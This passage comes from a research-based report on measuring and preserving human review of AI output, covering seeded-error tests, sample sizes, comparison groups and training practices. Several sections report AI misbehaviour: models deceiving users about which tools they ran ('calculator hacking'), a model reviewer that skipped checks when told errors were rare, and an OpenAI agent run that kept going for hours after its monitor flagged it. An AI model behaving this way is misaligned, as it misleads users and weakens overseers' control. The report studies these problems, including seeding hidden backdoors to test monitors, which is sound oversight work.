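These reversals involve only code that had already passed whatever review the projects did. Kraishan's counts imply that projects merged about 83% of Codex's pull requests and 76% of people's, but only 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Copilot's merged changes may have held up as well as people's partly because reviewers had rejected the bad ones. Its pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews each, although only about half of them had review records. Reviewers can therefore bear much of the burden of an agent's mistakes even when the finished product is as good as before.

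The number of pull requests can also be a poor measure of the work involved. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Claude Code's pull requests also waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. If the shop's agents wrote pull requests that large, its ten reviewers could fall behind even with no more than 120 arriving each day.

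Kraishan infers that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. That seems likely, but the study did not measure how many hours reviewers had or whether they caught fewer faults when busy. Agents have improved considerably since July 2025, which should reduce the faults in each change but also makes it easier for a developer to run several agents at once and send reviewers more to read.

### What people do with the time they save

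Whether reviewers receive more work depends partly on what their colleagues do with the time that AI saves. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. Three of the study's four authors were from Microsoft, which makes the tool.

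Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a reduction of 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before and spent as much time in meetings as they otherwise would have. The total number of documents they completed did not clearly increase, so a colleague who had to check those documents would have had roughly the same number to check. The researchers could see when people used each program but not what they wrote, so they could not tell whether the documents became longer or needed more correction.

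Danish workers also report using saved time for other work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Among chatbot users, who could give more than one answer, 85% said they used saved time for other tasks, about 30% said they put it back into the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

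Between 8% and 18% of users said that chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, with the share depending on what their employer had done to promote the technology. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

People who never use AI can end up checking it too. Of the Danish teachers who had not used chatbots, 10% said chatbots had added to their workload, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to students' use of AI. An employer that measured only the time its AI users saved would miss this work. *When Does AI Augment Work?* makes the same point about companies that count the time saved on a first draft but not the time other people spend verifying and repairing it.

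Managers do some of those repairs. Trattner cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work because a colleague had relied too heavily on AI. But 77% of all respondents said they reviewed AI-assisted work more carefully than work done without AI. If that is true, some people respond to AI by checking more, although they may not keep it up and may misjudge how careful they are.

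Organisations can also add a check after something goes wrong. In September 2023, the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written summary that wrongly reported that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. Haaland had taken part in a Viking-themed photo shoot, and the model misinterpreted a word. Trattner reports that at the newspapers he works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication. An evaluation done before such a change would underestimate how much checking takes place and leave out the editors' extra work.

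### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

The clearest reports of a bottleneck moving come from science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of survey respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Scientists can now produce ideas and analyses faster, but they can't make cells grow faster or easily automate experiments on animals.

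Checking AI output also takes up some of the time AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter, or over an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. The scientists estimated these figures themselves, and the researchers recruited them through online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users.

A backlog's effect on safety depends on what happens to the items while they wait. A hypothesis does little harm while it waits for an experiment, so a laboratory can let it wait. The danger in science is that researchers publish or act on results before anyone has tested them properly. The online shop is under more pressure than the laboratory to clear its backlog by merging code, and the clinic can't leave a patient without an answer for three weeks.

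Scientists seem to direct some of their attention to harder work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required greater scientific expertise. They may also have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT. The study comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and covers scientists enrolled in a plan for academic researchers.

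### Why some studies find little reorganisation

Other results suggest that AI has changed jobs very little. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2% on chatbot users' pay or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated an average time saving of 3%. If a typical worker saved that little, colleagues would have had little extra output to review.

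But pay and hours can stay the same while the work changes. A nurse who now spends eight hours checking complicated drafts records the same hours as when the drafts were a mix of simple and complicated ones. The Danish comparison could also miss changes that affect both users and non-users. For example, a teacher who avoids chatbots but spends evenings looking for AI-written homework is in the comparison group of non-users.

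Dillon and colleagues tested an early tool under conditions that made reorganisation unlikely. Their experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024, when each firm could buy only 300 licences. The median worker had one close colleague with access, or about 12% of the team. Even if that colleague had doubled their output, the team would have produced only about 12% more work to check.

A worker can decide alone to answer email differently, but has to agree with others before changing how long meetings last or who writes which documents. Dillon and colleagues think this explains why email changed and meetings did not. Their data offer only limited support, because results were similar for people with more and fewer colleagues who had Copilot. But even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average, so the experiment could not test what happens when a whole team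 has it.

Employers seem to strongly influence how much work changes. Workers with access to Copilot used it in 6% of weeks at the firm that used it least and 75% at the firm that used it most. Workers' firms predicted their use better than their earlier work habits did. In Denmark, workers were about twice as likely to report entirely new tasks if their employer encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots or offered training. These comparisons don't prove that employers' policies caused the differences, because companies may promote AI where it is already most useful.

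Many companies that use AI have not yet redesigned their workers' roles. *When Does AI Augment Work?* reports that 28.5% of firms in Singapore had adopted AI. Of these, 70.7% reported higher worker productivity, but only 18.9% reported redesigning roles and 6.2% reported cutting staff. A finding that little has changed may therefore be accurate for the first stage of adoption but not a good forecast of the next.

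Better tools and more time do not necessarily create more work for reviewers. A company might use a better agent to produce the same amount of code with fewer faults, or give the time it saves to its reviewers. But a small pilot is a poor way to find out which will happen. If the online shop gave agents to two of its developers for six months, its ten reviewers would probably cope easily, and the shop would learn little about the queue they would face once every developer had an agent.

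## How to measure a workflow that changes after deployment

An organisation that relies on human checks has to keep measuring them after the pilot ends. Its ordinary records will not show what share of errors the checks catch, because they leave out the errors nobody noticed. Evaluators can plant known errors in the work, test people without the AI, compare workplaces or days with and without it, or trace errors back to the check that missed them. Any of these methods can mislead, so it helps to use more than one.

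### Seeded errors

In the clinic, a pharmacist could take a correct draft, change the dose and put the draft in a nurse's queue. If the nurse approved it, the software would send the correct version instead, so no patient would receive the wrong dose. The share of these seeded errors that nurses catch estimates their detection rate. The clinic should also count how often nurses change correct doses, because a nurse who rejected every draft would catch every seeded error.

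Airports have used this method for at least 20 years. Threat Image Projection (TIP) software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the software immediately reveals that it was fictional. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.2 million of these events, involving 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

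Screeners who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones, so TIP is a useful way to compare screeners. It is less useful for estimating how many real threats they catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones, probably because some projected items look artificial and are easy to spot. In an earlier study, screeners thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic.

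Trends in the scores are also hard to interpret. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. If the clinic used the same 20 wrong doses all year, its nurses might catch more of them while missing more of the model's real mistakes. The clinic can reduce this risk by using each seeded error only once and basing new ones on mistakes staff have recently found.

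Seeding can also change how people work. TIP systems typically place fictional threats in 1% to 4% of bags, partly because people miss more threats when threats are rare. This may make passengers safer, but the scores then come from screeners who expect to see threats fairly often. Suppose the clinic adds 80 seeded errors to 10,000 drafts. If the model is wrong in 2% of drafts, seeding raises the share with mistakes only slightly, to 2.8%. If the model is wrong in only 0.2%, seeding makes mistakes five times as common, and the measured detection rate may overstate the share of mistakes nurses would catch if the clinic later stopped seeding.

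The error rate an AI reviewer expects can strongly affect how much it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model reviewed drafts that sometimes contained a wrong figure. It checked more when the researcher told it that errors were more common, and when told the rate was 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases. Human reviewers may respond differently.

Another objection is that artificial errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An evaluator who only inserted mistakes would therefore have overestimated how well these systems review papers. Litvak also does not know how closely the mix of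 planted errors matches the mix in real papers.

The clinic can partly meet this objection by planting several kinds of error and reporting each separately. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) asked 20 people to review an AI's data analysis containing eight planted defects. Reviewers could find five by reading the text, but had to compare a claim with its evidence to find the other three. Similarly, a nurse can spot a dose that is ten times too high by reading the draft, but has to open the patient's record to notice one that is wrong only because the patient has weak kidneys. If the clinic planted only obviously wrong doses, it would not learn whether nurses open the record.

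Organisations elsewhere could adopt the same test. American regulators already require medical laboratories to process samples whose correct results only the examiner knows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests sending wrong but harmless proposals to bank staff who approve AI agents' actions. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies report what share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, gets past both their automated monitors and their staff. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way. They know of no published test of the employees who review what such monitors flag. Anthropic's planted-command study tested people standing in for users, whose job differs from that of these employees.

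### How many errors a test needs

Suppose nurses caught 80% of mistakes in the trial, and the clinic wants to find out whether they still do. It uses two common statistical standards. A significance level of 5% means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed. A power of 80% means having an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a chosen size. If d₁ is the old detection rate and d₂ is the new one, the number of errors needed in each period is roughly

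n = 7.84 × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] / (d₁ − d₂)²

where 7.84 follows from the two standards. To tell 80% from 60%, the clinic needs 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 errors before the change and 80 after it.

The clinic could use the model's own mistakes instead of seeded ones, but someone would have to find them by rechecking every draft, including those the nurses approved. If 2% of drafts contain a mistake, they would have to recheck about 4,000 drafts to find 80.

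| Fall in detection rate | Seeded errors per period | Drafts to re-check per period |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 4,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 14,500 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,100 | 55,000 |

An error rate of about 2% is realistic for some medical work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which 1.47% of clinical summaries written by language models contained invented information and 3.45% left something out. At the 1.47% rate, someone would have to check about 5,400 summaries to find 80 with invented information.

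Re-checking 4,000 drafts at two minutes each takes 133 hours, while preparing 80 seeded errors takes 20 hours if a pharmacist needs 15 minutes for each. Re-checking also has its own bias, because the second reader will miss some mistakes too. If these are mostly the subtle ones that the nurses also missed, the clinic will overestimate its detection rate. It could still re-check a few hundred drafts once a year to see whether its seeded errors resemble the model's real ones.

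With only 80 errors per period, the clinic can detect a large decline but may easily miss a small one. If nurses catch 64 of 80 errors, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 89%. This interval assumes each error is an independent test. If some nurses catch far more than others, the clinic may need more errors, spread over as many nurses as possible.

### Tests without the AI

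Twice a year, the clinic could test nurses' unaided performance by giving each of them a set of patient messages without drafts and asking for the right dose. The test should also include some finished replies with wrong doses, to check whether nurses recognise mistakes. The clinic has to run the first test before it starts using the AI. The tests would mainly require staff time.

People usually try harder on a test than in everyday work, so the test shows what nurses can do rather than what they normally do. If nurses catch fewer seeded errors at work but do as well as ever on the test, they have probably become less attentive. If both results decline, they may be losing skill. More training would help with lost skill but do little for attention.

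Scores can also change because the test or the people changed. Nurses may remember old questions, so the clinic needs several versions of the test that are equally difficult. If the least skilled nurses leave, the average will rise even if nobody has improved. The clinic can avoid this error by comparing the same nurses over time and reporting newcomers separately.

### Comparing workplaces and days

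Seeded errors and skill tests measure people, but patients' safety depends on the whole workflow. To find out whether AI makes the workflow safer, a company with 20 clinics could use a staggered rollout, introducing the model at ten randomly chosen clinics in January and at the other ten a year later. Both groups would experience the same flu season and the same new drugs, so the company could separate the model's effect from other changes during the year. The veterans' health system in the US used a similar design to test AI in colonoscopy.

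A staggered rollout needs many sites. Nurses in one clinic share managers and habits, so a study of two clinics with 50 nurses each is closer to a comparison of two cases than of 100. The clinics that start late also have to wait for any benefit.

The comparison weakens once every clinic has the model. During the second year, the company can compare clinics in their second year of use with clinics in their first, which can show whether results get worse with longer use. But it can no longer compare either group with clinics without the model. If the most important changes in nurses' habits take three years, a one-year delay is too short. The company could keep a few clinics without the model for longer, but this is harder to justify if the early results are good. Long follow-up also has to cover both staff and patients, which follow-up in the MASAI trial did not.

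A single clinic can switch the model off on randomly chosen days and compare the same nurses with and without it, which takes fewer people than comparing clinics. Switching it off on one workday in 20 would give about 12 days of data a year, and the clinic would also learn how it would cope with an outage. Patients would wait longer on those days and might receive more wrong doses, so the clinic should do this only if it considers its work without the model safe enough.

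The results can make the model look better than it is if using it has made nurses worse at working without it, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests may happen. Nurses may also leave difficult messages until the model is back the next day. Regular days without AI give nurses practice working without it, so the results may not apply to clinics that never switch it off.

### How METR lost its comparison group

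METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has shown how quickly a comparison with work done without AI can become unreliable. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, it began a larger experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

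METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One developer said "my head's going to explode" from doing too much work the old way. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

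Withheld tasks can distort an experiment's result. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take four hours with or without AI, and the other half take two hours with AI and ten without. Across all tasks, AI reduces the average time from seven hours to three. If the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the experiment will show no time savings.

In METR's raw results, AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. It also had trouble measuring time because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

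METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer to use AI on either all tasks or none. The last option prevents developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them may refuse to join, and the experiment needs more participants to detect the same effect. METR also plans to use records of ordinary work, questionnaires and tests of AI agents alone, none of which requires anyone to give up AI.

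The experiment measured speed, but a study of human checks could lose its comparison group in the same way. Nurses who dislike working without the model might call in sick, swap shifts or postpone hard cases. The clinic should therefore measure its old workflow before it introduces the model, because it cannot later recreate a group in which every nurse still works the old way.

### What records can show

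Records take less work to collect than experiments because staff produce them anyway. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed each item, what kind of review it was, and whether AI helped with the review. The companies would also record any defects, their severity, and whether someone found them during review, after review or after release.

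The online shop could use such records to estimate how well its reviewers work. Suppose they found 60 faults in the code merged in March, and customers and later tests revealed another 20. The reviewers caught 60 of 80 known faults, or 75%. But if another 40 faults remain undiscovered, they caught only 50%. The estimate therefore depends on how hard people look for faults after release. If the shop stopped testing its finished product, it would find fewer of the faults its reviewers missed, and the estimate would rise even though the reviewers were no better.

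Recent months also look better than they should, because their faults have had less time to surface. The shop can correct for this by counting only the faults found within 90 days of each merge. It also has to define a review consistently, since a quick glance and a detailed audit can leave the same entry in the record. Bashi AI found that the entry may not even show whether a person made the decision.

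Approval rates, review times and reviewers' confidence are easy to collect but are weak evidence on their own. As the studies of code review showed, a high approval rate can reflect either better AI or weaker checking, and people can be confident in code whose defects they have missed. Review times may include breaks and don't measure mental effort, and a short review may come from an expert or from someone who skimmed.

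These measures become more useful in combination with a direct test of detection:

| Approval rate | Share of seeded errors caught | Errors found after approval | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Fall | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| Rises | Falls | Rise | Reviewers catch less |
| Rises | Falls | Steady or fall | Better AI is hiding weaker checking |
| Steady | Steady | Rise | The AI makes mistakes that the seeded errors do not resemble |

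Hsu and colleagues propose that banks combine approval times, edits and rejections with the results of seeded tests. If the records show that people approve nearly everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would stop classifying the system as one in which a person approves each important action, even if its settings require that approval. Their paper is a working draft and does not report how well this would work at a bank.

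How quickly people act on a problem matters too. Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding up the time it takes for a monitor to flag an AI agent's behaviour, for a person to look at it, and for someone to fix it. In an incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the agent's run for another 2.5 hours. A company that recorded only how soon reviews began would have missed that last delay.

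### Field evaluation programmes

Few organisations have the staff to design all of these tests themselves, and several programmes aim to provide shared methods. The furthest along is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs to observe what happens when people use AI "under controlled real-world conditions". Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

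The pilot tested each application with fixed prompts, red-teamers who tried to break its rules, and ordinary users. The users asked for spoiler-free information about a television series, planned a meal, or planned a trip, and then answered questions about how much they trusted the application. Annotators assessed 508 of the resulting conversations (NIST, 2025).

NIST published example scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. A meal-planning application looked riskier with fixed prompts (6.30) than with ordinary users (2.80), while a television application looked safer with fixed prompts (2.29) than with ordinary users (4.29). Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because only the scores for ordinary use include users' opinions.

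ARIA has so far produced a tested procedure and example results, but no evidence about how checking changes at work. Each pilot session paired one person with one application for a consumer task, and the pilot did not follow people for months. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations. It has also drafted a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, and accepted comments on it until October 6 (NIST, 2026). UMBC (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own risks and goals.

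*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage process that begins by asking the people affected what they need to know and ends with continuous monitoring. In its example, a school worries that teachers and students will rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators identify observable signs of this, such as whether teachers still review the chatbot's content, and track them over time. The process covers changes in workflow and whether people keep their skills over the long term. The example is an illustration, and the paper contains no results from a real school.

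The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, wants to run such studies on a large scale. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a testing sandbox in which large panels of remote participants would use commercial AI systems, and a metrics hub that would turn the results into indicators for managers. FRAME is still developing both. Remote panels could show how different people use the same tool, and repeated sessions could show habits forming. Remote testing would be less suited to measuring what happens in a clinic, where a nurse has a queue of patients, a manager and years of experience with one model.

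### Simulating deployment before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting a new model's behaviour from real conversations with an older one. The researchers take a random sample of these conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the new model misbehaves, for example by deceiving the user about which tools it has used. After release, the researchers compare the forecast with the model's actual behaviour. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

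The method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparisons where the problem's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual frequencies had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared it with the assumption that every problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 problems but no better overall, largely because many rates barely changed. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure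 was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their test software and the live product. They estimate that without these differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that changes in what users wrote were a smaller source of error, at least over a few months and between similar models.

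The method cannot fully capture changes in users' behaviour, because it holds the user's side of the conversation fixed. In the terms of performative prediction, it estimates a decoupled risk, which is the new model's risk under the conditions that the old one created. Suppose doctors used the old model to look up single facts, but trust the new one enough to paste in a whole record and ask for a treatment plan. The old conversations would contain few such requests. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but a few more turns would not reproduce months of growing trust.

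The simulation also estimates only how often the model is wrong, which is e in the clinic's formula, so the clinic would still need seeded errors to estimate d, how often people notice. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it differs from workplace use. The simulation is also likely to miss very rare problems. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

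For the typical problem, the rate of misbehaviour varied more between weeks under the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during this time, so changes in users may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one week may be out of date a few weeks later even if the model has not changed, which supports measuring it repeatedly.

### Surveillance and cost

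Staff may reasonably object that seeded errors and activity records are a form of surveillance, particularly if managers use the results to discipline people. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores, and European rules require additional training for those who score too low. Buser and colleagues recommend using scores this way only if they are reliable enough to separate good screeners from weak ones. Reaching that reliability took an average of 214 projected items per screener in each half-year.

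The clinic will have far fewer. If it divides 80 seeded errors equally among ten nurses, each gets eight. A nurse who catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch five or fewer of those eight about one time in five, just by chance. The clinic should therefore judge the check as a whole, not individual nurses. It can tell nurses that it plants errors without revealing which drafts contain them. The airport's screeners knew about TIP, and their scores still predicted the results of covert tests.

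Reporting only an average can hide a nurse who misses most errors. If nine nurses each catch 88% of errors and one catches 8%, the average is 80%, but patients whose replies go to that one nurse have almost no protection. The clinic could show nurses their own results in private and offer help to anyone who wants it, although a nurse with poor results might not ask.

The effort of measurement is a stronger objection for small organisations. A clinic that answers 1,000 messages a quarter would have to plant an error in 8% of its drafts to reach 80, which would take time and change how nurses read. Several small clinics could pool their results, but they might miss a problem at one of them. Organisations can also reasonably measure less where mistakes do little harm. But measurement can sometimes save enough reviewing time to justify the effort. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites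 a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would not have known that one system required about a third more reviewing.

### A list of assumptions about people

An evaluator can start by finding out which assumptions about people affect the conclusion most. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) does this for the American food-assistance programme by simulating a process in which AI flags possible payment errors and staff correct them. The study assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors they see. If staff review only what the AI flags, 17 jurisdictions reach their target when this rate is lowered to 60%, and 21 do when it is raised to 100%. If staff also carry out ordinary reviews,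 24 reach it at the lower rate and 27 at the higher one. Adding ordinary reviews therefore affects the result more than how well staff correct errors.

For each assumption, the evaluator can then record the measured value, the value at which the safety conclusion fails, and the date of the next measurement. Holmes and colleagues recommend recording which assumptions rest on evidence and which remain uncertain. Hsu and colleagues say a safety claim should expire on a fixed date or when something important changes, whichever comes first.

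Suppose the clinic concludes that it will send out no more wrong doses than it did before it had the model, when it sent 50 a month in 10,000 replies. Its list might look like the one below, which uses the invented figures from the worked calculation. Each limit assumes that the other values stay the same.

| Assumption | Measured value | Conclusion fails if | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
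| The model rarely gets a dose wrong | 2% of drafts | Above 5% | March 1, 2027, or when the model changes |
| Nurses catch most wrong doses | 80% (71% to 89%) | Below 50% | March 1, 2027, or when the model changes |
| Nurses read every draft | 100% | Below 62.5% | Every month |
| The pharmacist catches half of what nurses miss | 50% | No limit by itself | June 1, 2027, or when staffing changes |
| The number of messages stays similar | 10,000 a month | Above 25,000 | Every month |

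If the clinic also relies on nurses to work without the model during an outage, it should add their unaided test score and the lowest score it would accept.

The pharmacist's check has no limit of its own because the clinic could do without it if nurses caught at least 75% of wrong doses. But a test with 80 seeded errors cannot rule out a true catch rate of 71%, so the managers would need a larger test before they could safely drop the check.

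Small changes can also add up. If messages rise to 15,000 a month and nurses' detection rate falls to 65%, both values are still within their limits, but the clinic will send out about 53 wrong doses. The clinic therefore has to recalculate the total number of wrong doses whenever any value on the list changes.

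## Rules and practices meant to keep human checks working

If a clinic finds that its nurses are catching fewer wrong doses, it can replace their check, as Anthropic did with permission prompts, or try to repair it. Experiments support several ways to repair a check, but most of those experiments lasted only hours and used older kinds of automation. Lawmakers have been more willing to require human oversight than to require evidence that it works.

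Mitchell and colleagues list many practices for people who oversee AI agents. Developers can change what reviewers see and when an agent must stop for approval. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, control training, breaks, workloads and rewards. Mitchell and colleagues drew on earlier research but did not test the practices on people supervising agents, so many are still only recommendations. They advise combining several practices, partly because breaks, rotation and planted errors can help even when a reviewer's judgement has declined.

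### Regular practice without AI

Working without AI from time to time can keep a skill from fading, and it can also restore attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the effect on attention in a flight simulation in 1996. Midway through, some participants took over a monitoring task from the automation for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. They probably learned little in ten minutes, so the more likely explanation is that they had started watching again. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how often people would need to take over again.

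The evidence on skill comes from comparing people who practise more with people who practise less. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land far more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to routes, but the result suggests that long experience does not make up for a lack of recent practice.

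Some skills may not need this protection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. The paper treats it as an open question whether generative AI will be different, since it composes answers as well as calculating.

Suppose the clinic has its nurses write one reply in 20 without a draft, and that this takes five minutes instead of the two they need to check one. With 10,000 messages a month, this adds 25 hours of work and exposes 500 patients to any mistakes the nurses make on their own. Practising on old messages instead puts no patients at risk, but it adds about 42 hours because the practice replies don't answer any current messages.

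### Manual flying at American airlines

Aviation has the longest record of trying to preserve a skill that people rarely use because of automation. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a non-binding safety alert after an analysis of flight data found that errors during manual flying had increased. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions were suitable, and to emphasise manual flying in training. Later that year it adopted a binding rule, which from March 2019 required simulator training in flying by hand in situations such as very slow flight and unreliable airspeed readings.

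The US Department of Transportation's inspector general examined the FAA's oversight in January 2016 and found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA also lacked a sufficient process for assessing whether pilots could monitor the automation and fly without it. So three years after the alert, it had little way of knowing whether airlines had followed its advice or whether that had helped. The FAA issued another alert on manual flying in 2017 and fuller guidance in 2022, both as recommendations.

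Flying by hand on a clear day may also exercise the wrong skill. The pilots in Casner's study had more trouble with the thinking than with the controls, and a simulator session in which an instrument fails is better practice for the thinking. Similarly, a nurse who writes polite replies from scratch may get little practice at working out doses.

Airlines can enforce practice more easily than most employers. Pilots need a licence and must pass regular checks to keep flying, the FAA approves airlines' training programmes, and flight recorders capture what pilots do. These rules apply to every American airline, so competitors cannot save money by skipping simulator time. Pilots also face the same danger as their passengers. The clinic lacks these advantages. It can cheaply test nurses on old messages instead of using a simulator, but the tests are easy to cancel in a busy month unless a regulator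 or an insurer requires them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view first. The nurse would enter a dose before the software showed the draft, and the software would flag any difference.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people, along with two other designs that made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice immediately with an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction could easily reject the safer version.

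Asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's can also make them dismiss good advice. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer did not lengthen the task in the study, but it might at the clinic, where a nurse who now skims a draft in seconds would have to open the patient's record.

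The practice is therefore most useful where the reviewer is good at the task and the AI's mistakes are serious. The clinic could limit it to drafts that contain a dose. The MASAI trial included a similar step, so it can fit into a large workflow, but the trial did not test the step separately.

### Fewer requests and changes of reviewer

A reviewer who receives fewer requests can give each one more attention, provided the remaining requests are the important ones. Hospitals have tried this with warnings about dangerous drug combinations. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two American medical centres that used the same database of warnings. One centre ranked the warnings by severity, and the other displayed them all alike. Clinicians accepted 29% of the warnings at the centre that ranked them and 10% at the other. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%.

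The 100% overstates how much attention improved, because the most severe warnings there blocked the order and clinicians could not override them. The two centres may also have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that part of the benefit comes from deciding in advance which actions to block, so that no one can approve them in a hurry.

Someone has to decide which cases need a human check, and any mistake removes the check from a case that needed one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest specifying what an agent may do alone, having software verify whatever requires no judgement, and presenting related actions as one batch. A batch lets the reviewer see how the actions fit together, but a single careless click can approve all of them.

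Rotation is meant to limit fatigue by moving people to another task before their attention fades. European rules normally require airport screeners to stop looking at X-ray images after 20 minutes. In a four-month field study published in 2023, Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners continue for up to 60 minutes and compared them with 19 who kept to the 20-minute limit. Detection stayed stable over the longer sessions when the workload was low or average, but under a high workload screeners sped up and missed more as the session went on. The researchers suggested extending the limit to 40 minutes.

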